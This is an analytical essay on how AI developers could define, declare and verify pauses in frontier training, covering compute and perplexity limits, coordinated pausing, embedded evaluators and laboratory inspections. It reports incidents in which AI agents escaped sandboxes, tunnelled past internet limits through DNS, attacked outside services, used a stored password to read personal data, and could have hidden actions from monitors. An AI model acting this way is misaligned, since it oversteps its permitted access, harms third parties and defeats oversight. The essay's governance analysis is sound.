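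Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before they cross it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has not proposed a number for the limit. It also has not said who would enforce a limit or what role governments would play, as InfoCom points out in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

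The measure has a clear advantage over compute because it registers improvements in pretraining whether they come from more chips or a better algorithm. It also doesn't reach a maximum as quickly as exam scores do. But Pachocki himself lists serious problems, beginning with comparisons between laboratories, which train on different data and use different tests. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one laboratory's model reads a word as two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, while another's reads it as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4. Both models give the word the same probability, but the first has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and the second 1.39.

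Dividing by the length of the text removes this distortion. Both models in the example need two bits of information for eight letters, or 0.25 bits per byte. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, a result quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this unit when Microsoft published the result. Microsoft's score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft splits text the same way and OpenAI lent it the test. This was a special case, since the test consists of OpenAI's internal code. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI published for its own models.

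Gains from reasoning are a bigger problem for a perplexity limit. Pachocki acknowledges that training a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, which was larger, but might have let through GPT-5.2, which was much more capable than either. A perplexity limit alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

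Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear at which score. The lowest possible score is also unknown. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger gains in ability, so a fixed step of 0.05 would allow larger and larger gains. Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful, mainly for following one company's models over time, which seems right. To work as a legal limit, it would need a shared secret test and a second rule for whatever happens after pretraining.

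### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

The second rule could limit the compute that a developer adds to an existing model. Even fairly small additions can matter a great deal. A reinforcement-learning run with a tenth of the compute in the earlier example would need 1.45 million chip-days, or about two weeks on 100,000 chips. An inspector would have much less time to notice it than to notice a five-month pretraining run.

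The developer can read the amount from its own job records. It is harder for outsiders to measure, because reinforcement learning consists largely of the same inference that serves customers. A developer can also easily relabel a run. The two-week halt that OpenAI disclosed in August, before its broader pause in September, applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, so whether a run had to stop depended on the company's plans for the model. Under such a rule, a developer could continue the same training on a research model and decide later to sell it.

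A stricter rule would freeze the weights of every model above a certain capability and allow only registered changes. This is easier to state than a limit on reinforcement learning because it depends on whether the weights have changed, not why. It would not cover improvements in the software around a model or the extra computation a model can use before it answers. Barnett and colleagues treat training, post-training and inference as separate activities that an authority may need to restrict. They argue that if a dangerous model already exists, restricting inference becomes more relevant than preventing new training.

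### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before staff use it in research on more capable successors. The wait restricts one use of inference and gives human researchers time to study the model before it begins to influence its successor. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

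Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A government agency could extend the wait substantially. In a passage that Häggström reproduces, he presents this as a way to draw a line within a wide range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same.

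How much the wait slows research depends on how often new models arrive. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. If each advanced the frontier and that pace continued, a 14-day wait would usually end before the next model was ready. A wait of 60 to 90 days would usually keep capability researchers at least one model behind, though they could still use older models.

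The rule needs a start date, an end date and a record of what each model did in between, and only the record is hard to obtain. The company has the logs, but most of its engineers use AI for many purposes at once. A model that repairs a shared training program for a safety team has also improved it for the capability team. The rule also depends on what counts as an advance, so a developer could release several small upgrades and claim that none was significant. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches article critical of Anthropic, objects that Amodei names nobody who will check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model.

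A rule based on how much AI contributes to research would be even harder to apply. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since an individual's gain in speed doesn't carry over to the whole company. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae. A waiting period requires someone to know whether staff used the model for capability research, but not how much it helped.

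### Research itself

The most complete rule would forbid research that makes AI more capable, whether people or AI systems do it. Barnett and colleagues suggest that authorities could identify and ban particular lines of algorithmic research, and that developers could instruct their models to refuse such work. They see no technological hurdle to instructing the models, but expect that the ban would take significant effort.

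The case for pausing research as well as training is that laboratories can use ideas found during a pause once it ends. Pachocki notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks models could produce an "avalanche" of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. If laboratories stopped large runs but kept collecting these ideas, the first run after the pause could bring a much larger jump in capability than the one they had postponed. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run has this weakness, because smaller-scale research continues.

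Nobody has a good unit for measuring AI research. An authority could count staff, experiments or the compute that a company devotes to them, but none of these shows whether someone has had an important idea. Compliance with a ban on publication would be easy to observe, but the ban would mainly hide progress from outsiders. To check the work itself, inspectors would need to see researchers' computers and talk to their colleagues. A research ban would also have to define AI research separately from ordinary computer science, which is difficult because a faster method of multiplying matrices helps weather forecasters as well as AI developers. For these reasons, a research ban makes more sense as a supplement to limits on training than as a replacement for them.

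### What a rule would exempt

The case for an exemption is strongest for safety research, because most supporters of a pause want it to give safety researchers time. Anthropic exempts alignment, safety and security work from its 14-day wait once it has confirmed that a model is safe to use internally. Some of this work is clearly defensive. According to The Straits Times, Amodei wrote in his November essay that the delay to pretraining had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

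Other safety work also makes models more useful. For example, training on human ratings made models more likely to follow instructions and less likely to produce harmful answers, and it helped turn them into popular products. In Anthropic's experiment, the company itself decides whether a project counts as safety work. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could decide instead, which would be an improvement if the evaluator reviewed projects before they began. A pause could also define the exemption by what researchers do rather than why they do it. Researchers would then be free to study existing frontier models but not to train stronger ones.

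Small models need a different test because they are cheap, many companies and universities build them, and a ban would be expensive to enforce and add little safety. But frontier developers also use small runs to try out ideas for large ones, and a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP together use 10^26, California's threshold. A rule that exempts small runs could therefore limit each developer's total compute per year. It would also have to restrict distillation from frontier models, which can make a small model more capable than its own training compute would suggest.

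Narrow scientific models do one kind of job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. A model that handles only protein sequences cannot write software or improve its successor, so there is little reason to include it in a pause intended to prevent loss of control. Someone could still use a biological model to help design a weapon, and separate rules would have to cover that risk. An exemption should depend on what the model can take in and produce, because a general language model with extra training on biology papers is still a general model.

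Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples from a particular business or subject. Thousands of companies do this with models whose weights anyone can download. It normally takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, but it is the same operation as other post-training. An unlimited exemption would therefore bring back the loophole for reinforcement learning. A rule could allow additions of up to, say, 1% of the original compute, counted from the day the pause began. For the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that would be about 145,000 chip-days, or a day and a half on 100,000 chips. Developers would sometimes need more to repair a model already in service, for example if users found a way to make it give instructions for a weapon. An authority could approve such repairs quickly if outside testers compared the model before and after and found no new abilities.

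## Declaring a pause in public

Once a company has decided what to stop, it must tell people who cannot see inside its data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic each did this twice in 2026. OpenAI explained its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its second in an incident report, which Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes at length. For Anthropic, the main accounts are Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Amodei's November essay and the company's share filing, which NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarises.

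| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments; some cybersecurity tests | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
| **What continued** | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work on less capable models | Other training | Smaller research projects; some product releases |
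| **Trigger** | The Hugging Face attack; signs that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking ability | An agent got around its internet restrictions | Models took unauthorised actions during tests | No incident, according to Amodei |
| **Dates** | Two weeks, dates not given; the large run was still on hold on 18 August | 20 or 25 September to 1 October | Several weeks, disclosed by 1 September | November 2026 to January 2027 or later |
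| **Condition for resuming** | More evidence of alignment, for the large run | Gap closed and further attack tests done | Security criteria for each reassigned team | Anthropic satisfied with its progress |
| **What outsiders could confirm** | The attack, but not the pause | Flaws in OpenAI's systems, but not the repairs | The incidents and perhaps the staff moves | That Anthropic told investors of a delay |

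### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's August measures went beyond the widely reported two-week halt. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed this work job by job and let some of it restart. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest run on hold. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave no start or end date for the two weeks, but its use of the past tense suggests they were over.

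OpenAI published some standards specific enough to test. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

A month later, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post, in an environment that should have had no live internet access. When its searches failed, it found that it could still send queries through the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was five times the limit announced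 in August. The public knows about the lapse only because OpenAI reported it, but a company has little reason to invent such a failure.

Even the length of the September pause is uncertain. OpenAI counts 11 days from 20 September, but on that day it stopped only the affected run, whose model it has since abandoned. It "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates that decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If so, the wider pause lasted six days. Condon also suggests that the agents' behaviour on those websites prompted the pause, while OpenAI's report attributes it to the chatbot incident.

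OpenAI had promised to resume training only after it had closed the gap and attacked its own systems in further tests. According to The Tribune, its agents escaped from isolated environments during those tests, moved between systems and reached the live internet before OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. Nobody outside the company confirmed the repairs before training restarted. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

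### Anthropic's two pauses

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, after its models had broken out of cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks. According to Axios, around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. A journalist could check the staff moves more easily than the pause in training, because the 150 engineers have many colleagues, some of whom talk to the press.

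Anthropic gave more detail about the incidents on 26 October, when it filed for its stock market listing. Four models had reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read an individual's personal data. NDTV describes these failures as previously undisclosed, so Anthropic had not volunteered these details before it filed.

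The winter delay has a different purpose. It is meant to make Anthropic's weights harder to steal and its next model better aligned, and Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees to this work. Mathur reports that the company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

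### The start date that nobody saw

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the change to it. A company whose run was delayed for ordinary reasons, such as a failed experiment or a late chip delivery, could make the same announcement.

The best evidence against this suspicion is the filing of 26 October, in which Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It had therefore decided on the delay before the original start month began, and five weeks before Amodei publicly presented it as a safety measure. The disclosure appeared among the risk factors, where Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

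Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company for damages over a materially false statement in such a filing, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something.

But the law deters companies from hiding setbacks better than it deters them from training in secret. People who buy its shares lose money when a company hides a setback, so blaming security for a delay caused by a failed experiment would be risky. If Anthropic announced a delay but secretly trained on schedule, its shareholders would own part of a company that was further ahead than they thought, and they would have little loss to sue over. The Securities and Exchange Commission could still act against a false filing, but shareholder lawsuits do least to prevent a secret run, which is what rivals and governments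 worry about most. The filing makes it likely that Anthropic postponed a run, but it is much weaker evidence that no comparable run took place.

### What a checkable declaration would contain

A company could make its declaration much easier to check by adding a few facts. The middle column below is an illustration, and its numbers would depend on the purpose of the pause.

| Item | A checkable version | Anthropic's winter delay, as reported |
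|---|---|---|
| Scope | No pretraining run above 10^25 FLOP, and at most 1% more compute on any existing model | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
| Start time | A day and hour after which job records must show no such run | November, with no day |
| Sites and chips | Every large data centre the company owns or rents, with the number of chips in each | None reported |
| Permitted work | Named activities, each with a compute budget | Smaller-scale research |
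| Verifier | A named organisation that can read the job records | None reported for the delay |
| Resumption criteria | Tests written down in advance, and someone outside the company to judge the results | Anthropic's own satisfaction |
| Reporting dates | A report every two weeks, and public notice before training restarts | January |

With a chip count and a compute budget, a verifier can check whether a company's records account for all its computing capacity. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and pauses for six weeks, giving it 8.4 million chip-days. Its records show 6.3 million used to serve customers, 1.2 million used for permitted research and 0.6 million idle, which leaves 0.3 million unexplained. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier, that is enough for a run of about 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, but only 2% of what the largest run with a published estimate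 required. The verifier could conclude that the company had probably not trained a frontier model from scratch, and ask how it used the unexplained chip-days. Without a chip count, the company could leave an entire data centre out of its records and the total would still look right.

The declaration needs to include a promise of notice before training restarts. In October, OpenAI had been training again for 22 days before it told the public. The declaration also needs to name a verifier from the start, because job records are easier to alter after the fact. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could verify a pause if their agreement with the company allowed them to report what they found.

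Companies have good reasons to keep some details of a pause secret. A list of the buildings that hold a frontier model's weights would help thieves. Competitors can use chip counts to work out how large the next model could be, and job records can reveal new algorithms. A company should also not describe a security flaw before the people affected can fix it. These reasons don't apply to the scope of a pause, its dates or the name of the verifier. The rest could go into a confidential annex that only the verifier reads, though this would make the verifier a target for theft too.

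A company could even prove its original start date without revealing it in advance. It would write down the date and size of its next run, add a long random number and publish a hash, a short code calculated from the document. Any change to the document produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash. If the company later announces a delay, it releases the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the document is unchanged. A dishonest company could prepare several plans with different dates and release the most convenient one, so the verifier should accept only one plan per run. The method also can't show that the company ever meant to keep to its plan.

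### Promises to stop if others stop

Anthropic once pledged to stop development if its safeguards were not adequate, regardless of what its rivals did. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for increasingly dangerous models. The company dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

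Under the new policy, a company with a lead still has a limited duty to delay. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario that quotes an appendix to the policy, describes an Anthropic that is two months ahead and finds its next model unsafe. It must delay "as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up its lead, which would take two months at most if its rivals keep going at the same speed. According to Amodei, the real companies are often only a few months apart, so the policy would rarely require a pause longer than that, however serious the danger.

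In June Anthropic proposed a pause in which it would slow down only if its rivals verifiably did the same. The company argued in a blog post, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that everyone would benefit from a way to slow frontier development or halt it for a while. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that the company compared the idea to the international regulation of nuclear weapons, and that any such mechanism would have to prevent laboratories from continuing in secret, probably by having them check one another. OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments must ultimately make the rules.

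Tech Trenches dismissed the June offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Even if every company wanted to stop, none would go first if each had promised to stop only once the others verifiably had. Someone has to collect the promises and, once everyone has signed, announce a common start time for the pause.

### Coordinated pausing

An early design for such an arrangement came from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Their scheme has five steps:

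1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and release of similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the investigation.
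5. Developers resume when they have reached a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a contract with one another that includes penalties. They could all hire the same auditor, who would test their models, notify the others of a failure and decide when work could resume. Finally, the law could require them to pause until a regulator lets them resume. Alaga and Schuett wanted a legal requirement eventually, but considered the shared auditor a promising compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They preferred any of the other versions to the voluntary one, which is closest to what happened in 2026.

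On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. If the companies had signed up to the scheme and this had counted as a failed test, Anthropic and Google would have had to pause work on similar models. The companies would still have had to agree on which models were similar to Astra, which Alaga and Schuett left open. Anthropic did pause some of its training, but because of its own incidents.

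They also recognised that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or a trailing one might do so to catch up. A shared auditor makes both harder, since a developer can't stop everyone else by declaring its own model dangerous. But the companies would have to trust the auditor, because a mistaken pause could cost them billions of dollars. A contract alone might not stop a company with a very valuable model, which could pay the penalty and continue. Anthropic's June proposal would probably need rival laboratories to check each other, a method that had only modest support in a survey of 51 experts cited by Alaga and Schuett, with an average rating of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2.

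### Competition law

Competitors that agree to halt production look like a cartel. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. A joint pause would limit what the companies produce and could raise the price of the models already on sale.

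A good motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that it could forbid competitive bidding because bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would be making a very similar argument if they defended a pause by saying that competition makes AI unsafe.

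Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the risk. Each company could commit to pausing without discussing its plans with the others, or sign a separate agreement with an auditor who passes on test results. The companies should avoid restrictions on price or output that would let them profit, and they should not punish a developer that refuses to join. They could also consult the competition authorities first. Following this advice would make a joint pause much less effective, because companies that cannot discuss their plans will struggle to agree on when to start or what to cover. A government could solve the problem by granting an exemption, as governments have done in other industries, or by ordering the pause.

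Competition law can't explain why a company has not paused on its own, because a company that stops alone makes no agreement with anyone. The law also does not prevent any company from publishing a checkable declaration. In an August post copied in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

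### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Scientists have kept a voluntary moratorium before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). The letter named the types of experiment to avoid, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. It also called for an international meeting to discuss the hazards. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

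As far as anyone knows, laboratories did stop, although no inspector checked. The letter was more specific than any company announcement of 2026, and researchers had a meeting to wait for. Secret work would also have gained them little. Biologists in 1974 built their careers by publishing results, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have meant admitting to it to colleagues who reviewed grant applications. An AI company, by contrast, can train a model in secret, use it internally for months and eventually sell access without ever saying when it was trained.

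## Inspecting a laboratory from the inside

An AI company can hide a training run from the public much more easily than from its own staff. Engineers have to start the run, restart it when chips fail and store the results, and the company's computers log each step. An outsider who could read those logs and question those engineers would be well placed to confirm a pause. Six METR employees have had roughly that access at Anthropic since October 2026.

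### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Six METR researchers are embedded evaluators at Anthropic, meaning outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on its safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The researchers have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the broadcaster CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

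Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, and so far METR is the only one. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

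These terms were in dispute until shortly before the announcement. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to two unnamed people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone to evaluate two laboratories at once. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. In September, Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control".

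The published terms do not require METR to confirm a pause, but it probably could. METR has already learned when unreleased Anthropic models finished training, and the redaction categories that UA.News lists would not obviously cover a statement that no pretraining run had begun. Anthropic treats details of compute and training as commercially sensitive, so METR might have to publish its conclusion without the supporting chip counts. METR's staff are in the building during Anthropic's winter delay, and the company could easily ask them to confirm it.

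Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners in large banks, but Krell points out that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. His objection applies mainly to METR's broad task of assessing Anthropic's risks, because confirming that no large training run has taken place requires far less reading.

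Adding staff would do less to fix the evaluators' dependence on the company. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and could decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents affected what they wrote and redacted.

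METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later. Reporting a secret training run would test the relationship much more severely. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings and be protected from retaliation, but no law yet guarantees either.

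### OpenAI's matching promise

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company named the first four, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or internal workings of AI models. Their access is much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the safeguards that control them. OpenAI selects the employees they can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly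 the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Transluce concedes there that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that Altman had not kept his promise. That seems a fair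 reading of the terms.

The published tasks of OpenAI's evaluators do not include confirming a pause either. METR comes closest, because it will examine saved copies of a model and training records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It could probably tell whether that run had continued, but not whether OpenAI had started another. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A verifier could not do its job under that rule, because a model trained during a pause would almost certainly be internal.

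### Whole-laboratory inspection

The broadest proposal for inspecting laboratories is in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026. American and Chinese inspectors would be placed inside the frontier companies of both countries. They could walk around offices and data centres, question employees and read company records, but they could not change anything. Companies would not need to build much for the inspectors, because they already log their experiments. The commentary claims that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes.

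| What inspectors examine | What a forbidden run would leave there | How a company might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler (the program that assigns chips to tasks) | A job occupying many chips for weeks | A false label, or many small jobs |
| Compute allocation and chip activity | Chips working hard without a matching permitted job | Altered logs |
| Code repositories | Changes to training code, settings for a new model | A separate copy of the code |
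| Meetings and messages | Discussion of progress, faults and deadlines | Private phones |
| Data centres | Machines and power use missing from the records | Work at another site |

Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them for a forbidden run that it labels as customer inference. Inspectors would begin with the jobs that use the most compute. They would see that this job had grown while the number of customer requests had not. They would then open the program it was running and see that it regularly saved new copies of the model, which training code does and inference code does not. They would also ask the engineers on duty what the job was for. In six weeks, 20,000 chips could perform nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, so inspectors would need to look within days or weeks.

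The company could instead divide the work into jobs too small to attract attention. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 290,000 chip-days. If inspectors read every job of more than 1,000 chip-days, the company would have to split the run into at least 290 jobs. If inspectors also read a random 1% of the smaller jobs, the probability of missing all 290 would be 0.99^290, or about 5%. They would still have to recognise a piece of the run when they read one, but each piece has to load the weights saved by an earlier piece, so finding one would lead them to the others.

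AI Frontiers does not estimate how many inspectors this would take. In six weeks, 200,000 chips supply 8.4 million chip-days, so at most 8,400 jobs can use 1,000 chip-days or more. At half an hour per job, about 18 people working 40 hours a week could review them all in the same six weeks. The real number of large jobs would be lower, because some would use far more than 1,000 chip-days. However, interviews, night shifts and visits to data centres would need extra staff. A few dozen inspectors per company seems a reasonable guess for checking large runs.

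AI Frontiers suggests that AI agents could do much of the reading, but the Hugging Face investigation gives reason for caution. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, who wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators also noticed gaps in the transcripts they were given, and received a more complete set only on their last visit. Inspectors therefore need to draw records directly from the company's systems rather than wait for employees to select them.

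Inspections could arguably start soon because they require no new invention. American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, and AI Frontiers argues that reading work logs should be no harder. This argument is convincing for large training runs, which inspectors can count, but less so for the proposal's other aims, such as limiting autonomous AI research, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work. Nobody has tried inspecting a whole laboratory, and in the closest trial, METR's at Anthropic, the company took part willingly.

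The most obvious objection is that inspection exposes trade secrets, since an inspector who can read training code can learn how to train a better model. AI Frontiers replies that governments could steal these secrets anyway, by bribing employees or hacking the companies. This may persuade a government that has few secrets left to lose, but companies also fear losing theirs to each other. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's winter delay, which is partly meant to prevent such theft. An inspector with read-only access cannot sabotage a run but can still memorise an algorithm or notice a weakness in the company's security. For a pause in large runs, inspectors could start with chip activity and job records, and read the code only if the two did not match.

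### Why research is harder to check

A company that stopped its large runs could continue to look for better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify a ban on such work, but leaves open which research to ban. Scher cites a study by his colleague Barnett of the new techniques used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the techniques had required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much calculation in under four days at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. The largest run with a published estimate used half a million times as much, and Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips as small as eight.

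Several facts make the task easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. If frontier research became illegal, Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

AI could remove the advantage of watching a small group of researchers. Once models can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but few experts, so inspectors will have fewer people to question. A government that wants to verify research limits therefore has reason to start before AI can replace the researchers. However, monitoring an AI model raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

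Scher lists 28 mechanisms, some of which prevent forbidden research without verifying anything:

| Target | Number | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering, search warrants | Mostly established methods, but lie detectors are unreliable |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI code review, signed statements by staff | Signed statements are easy to introduce; code review needs work |
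| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, checks on what models are asked to do | Much research and development needed |
| Spread of AI models and methods | 3 | Protecting weights, algorithms and data | Companies can improve security now, but probably not enough to stop a powerful state |

Scher considers four mechanisms straightforward to introduce: whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering, and signed statements in which several employees certify that no forbidden research is taking place. But he thinks the signed statements would be ineffective against a highly competent violator. Resident auditors have a better precedent, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

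### Interviews

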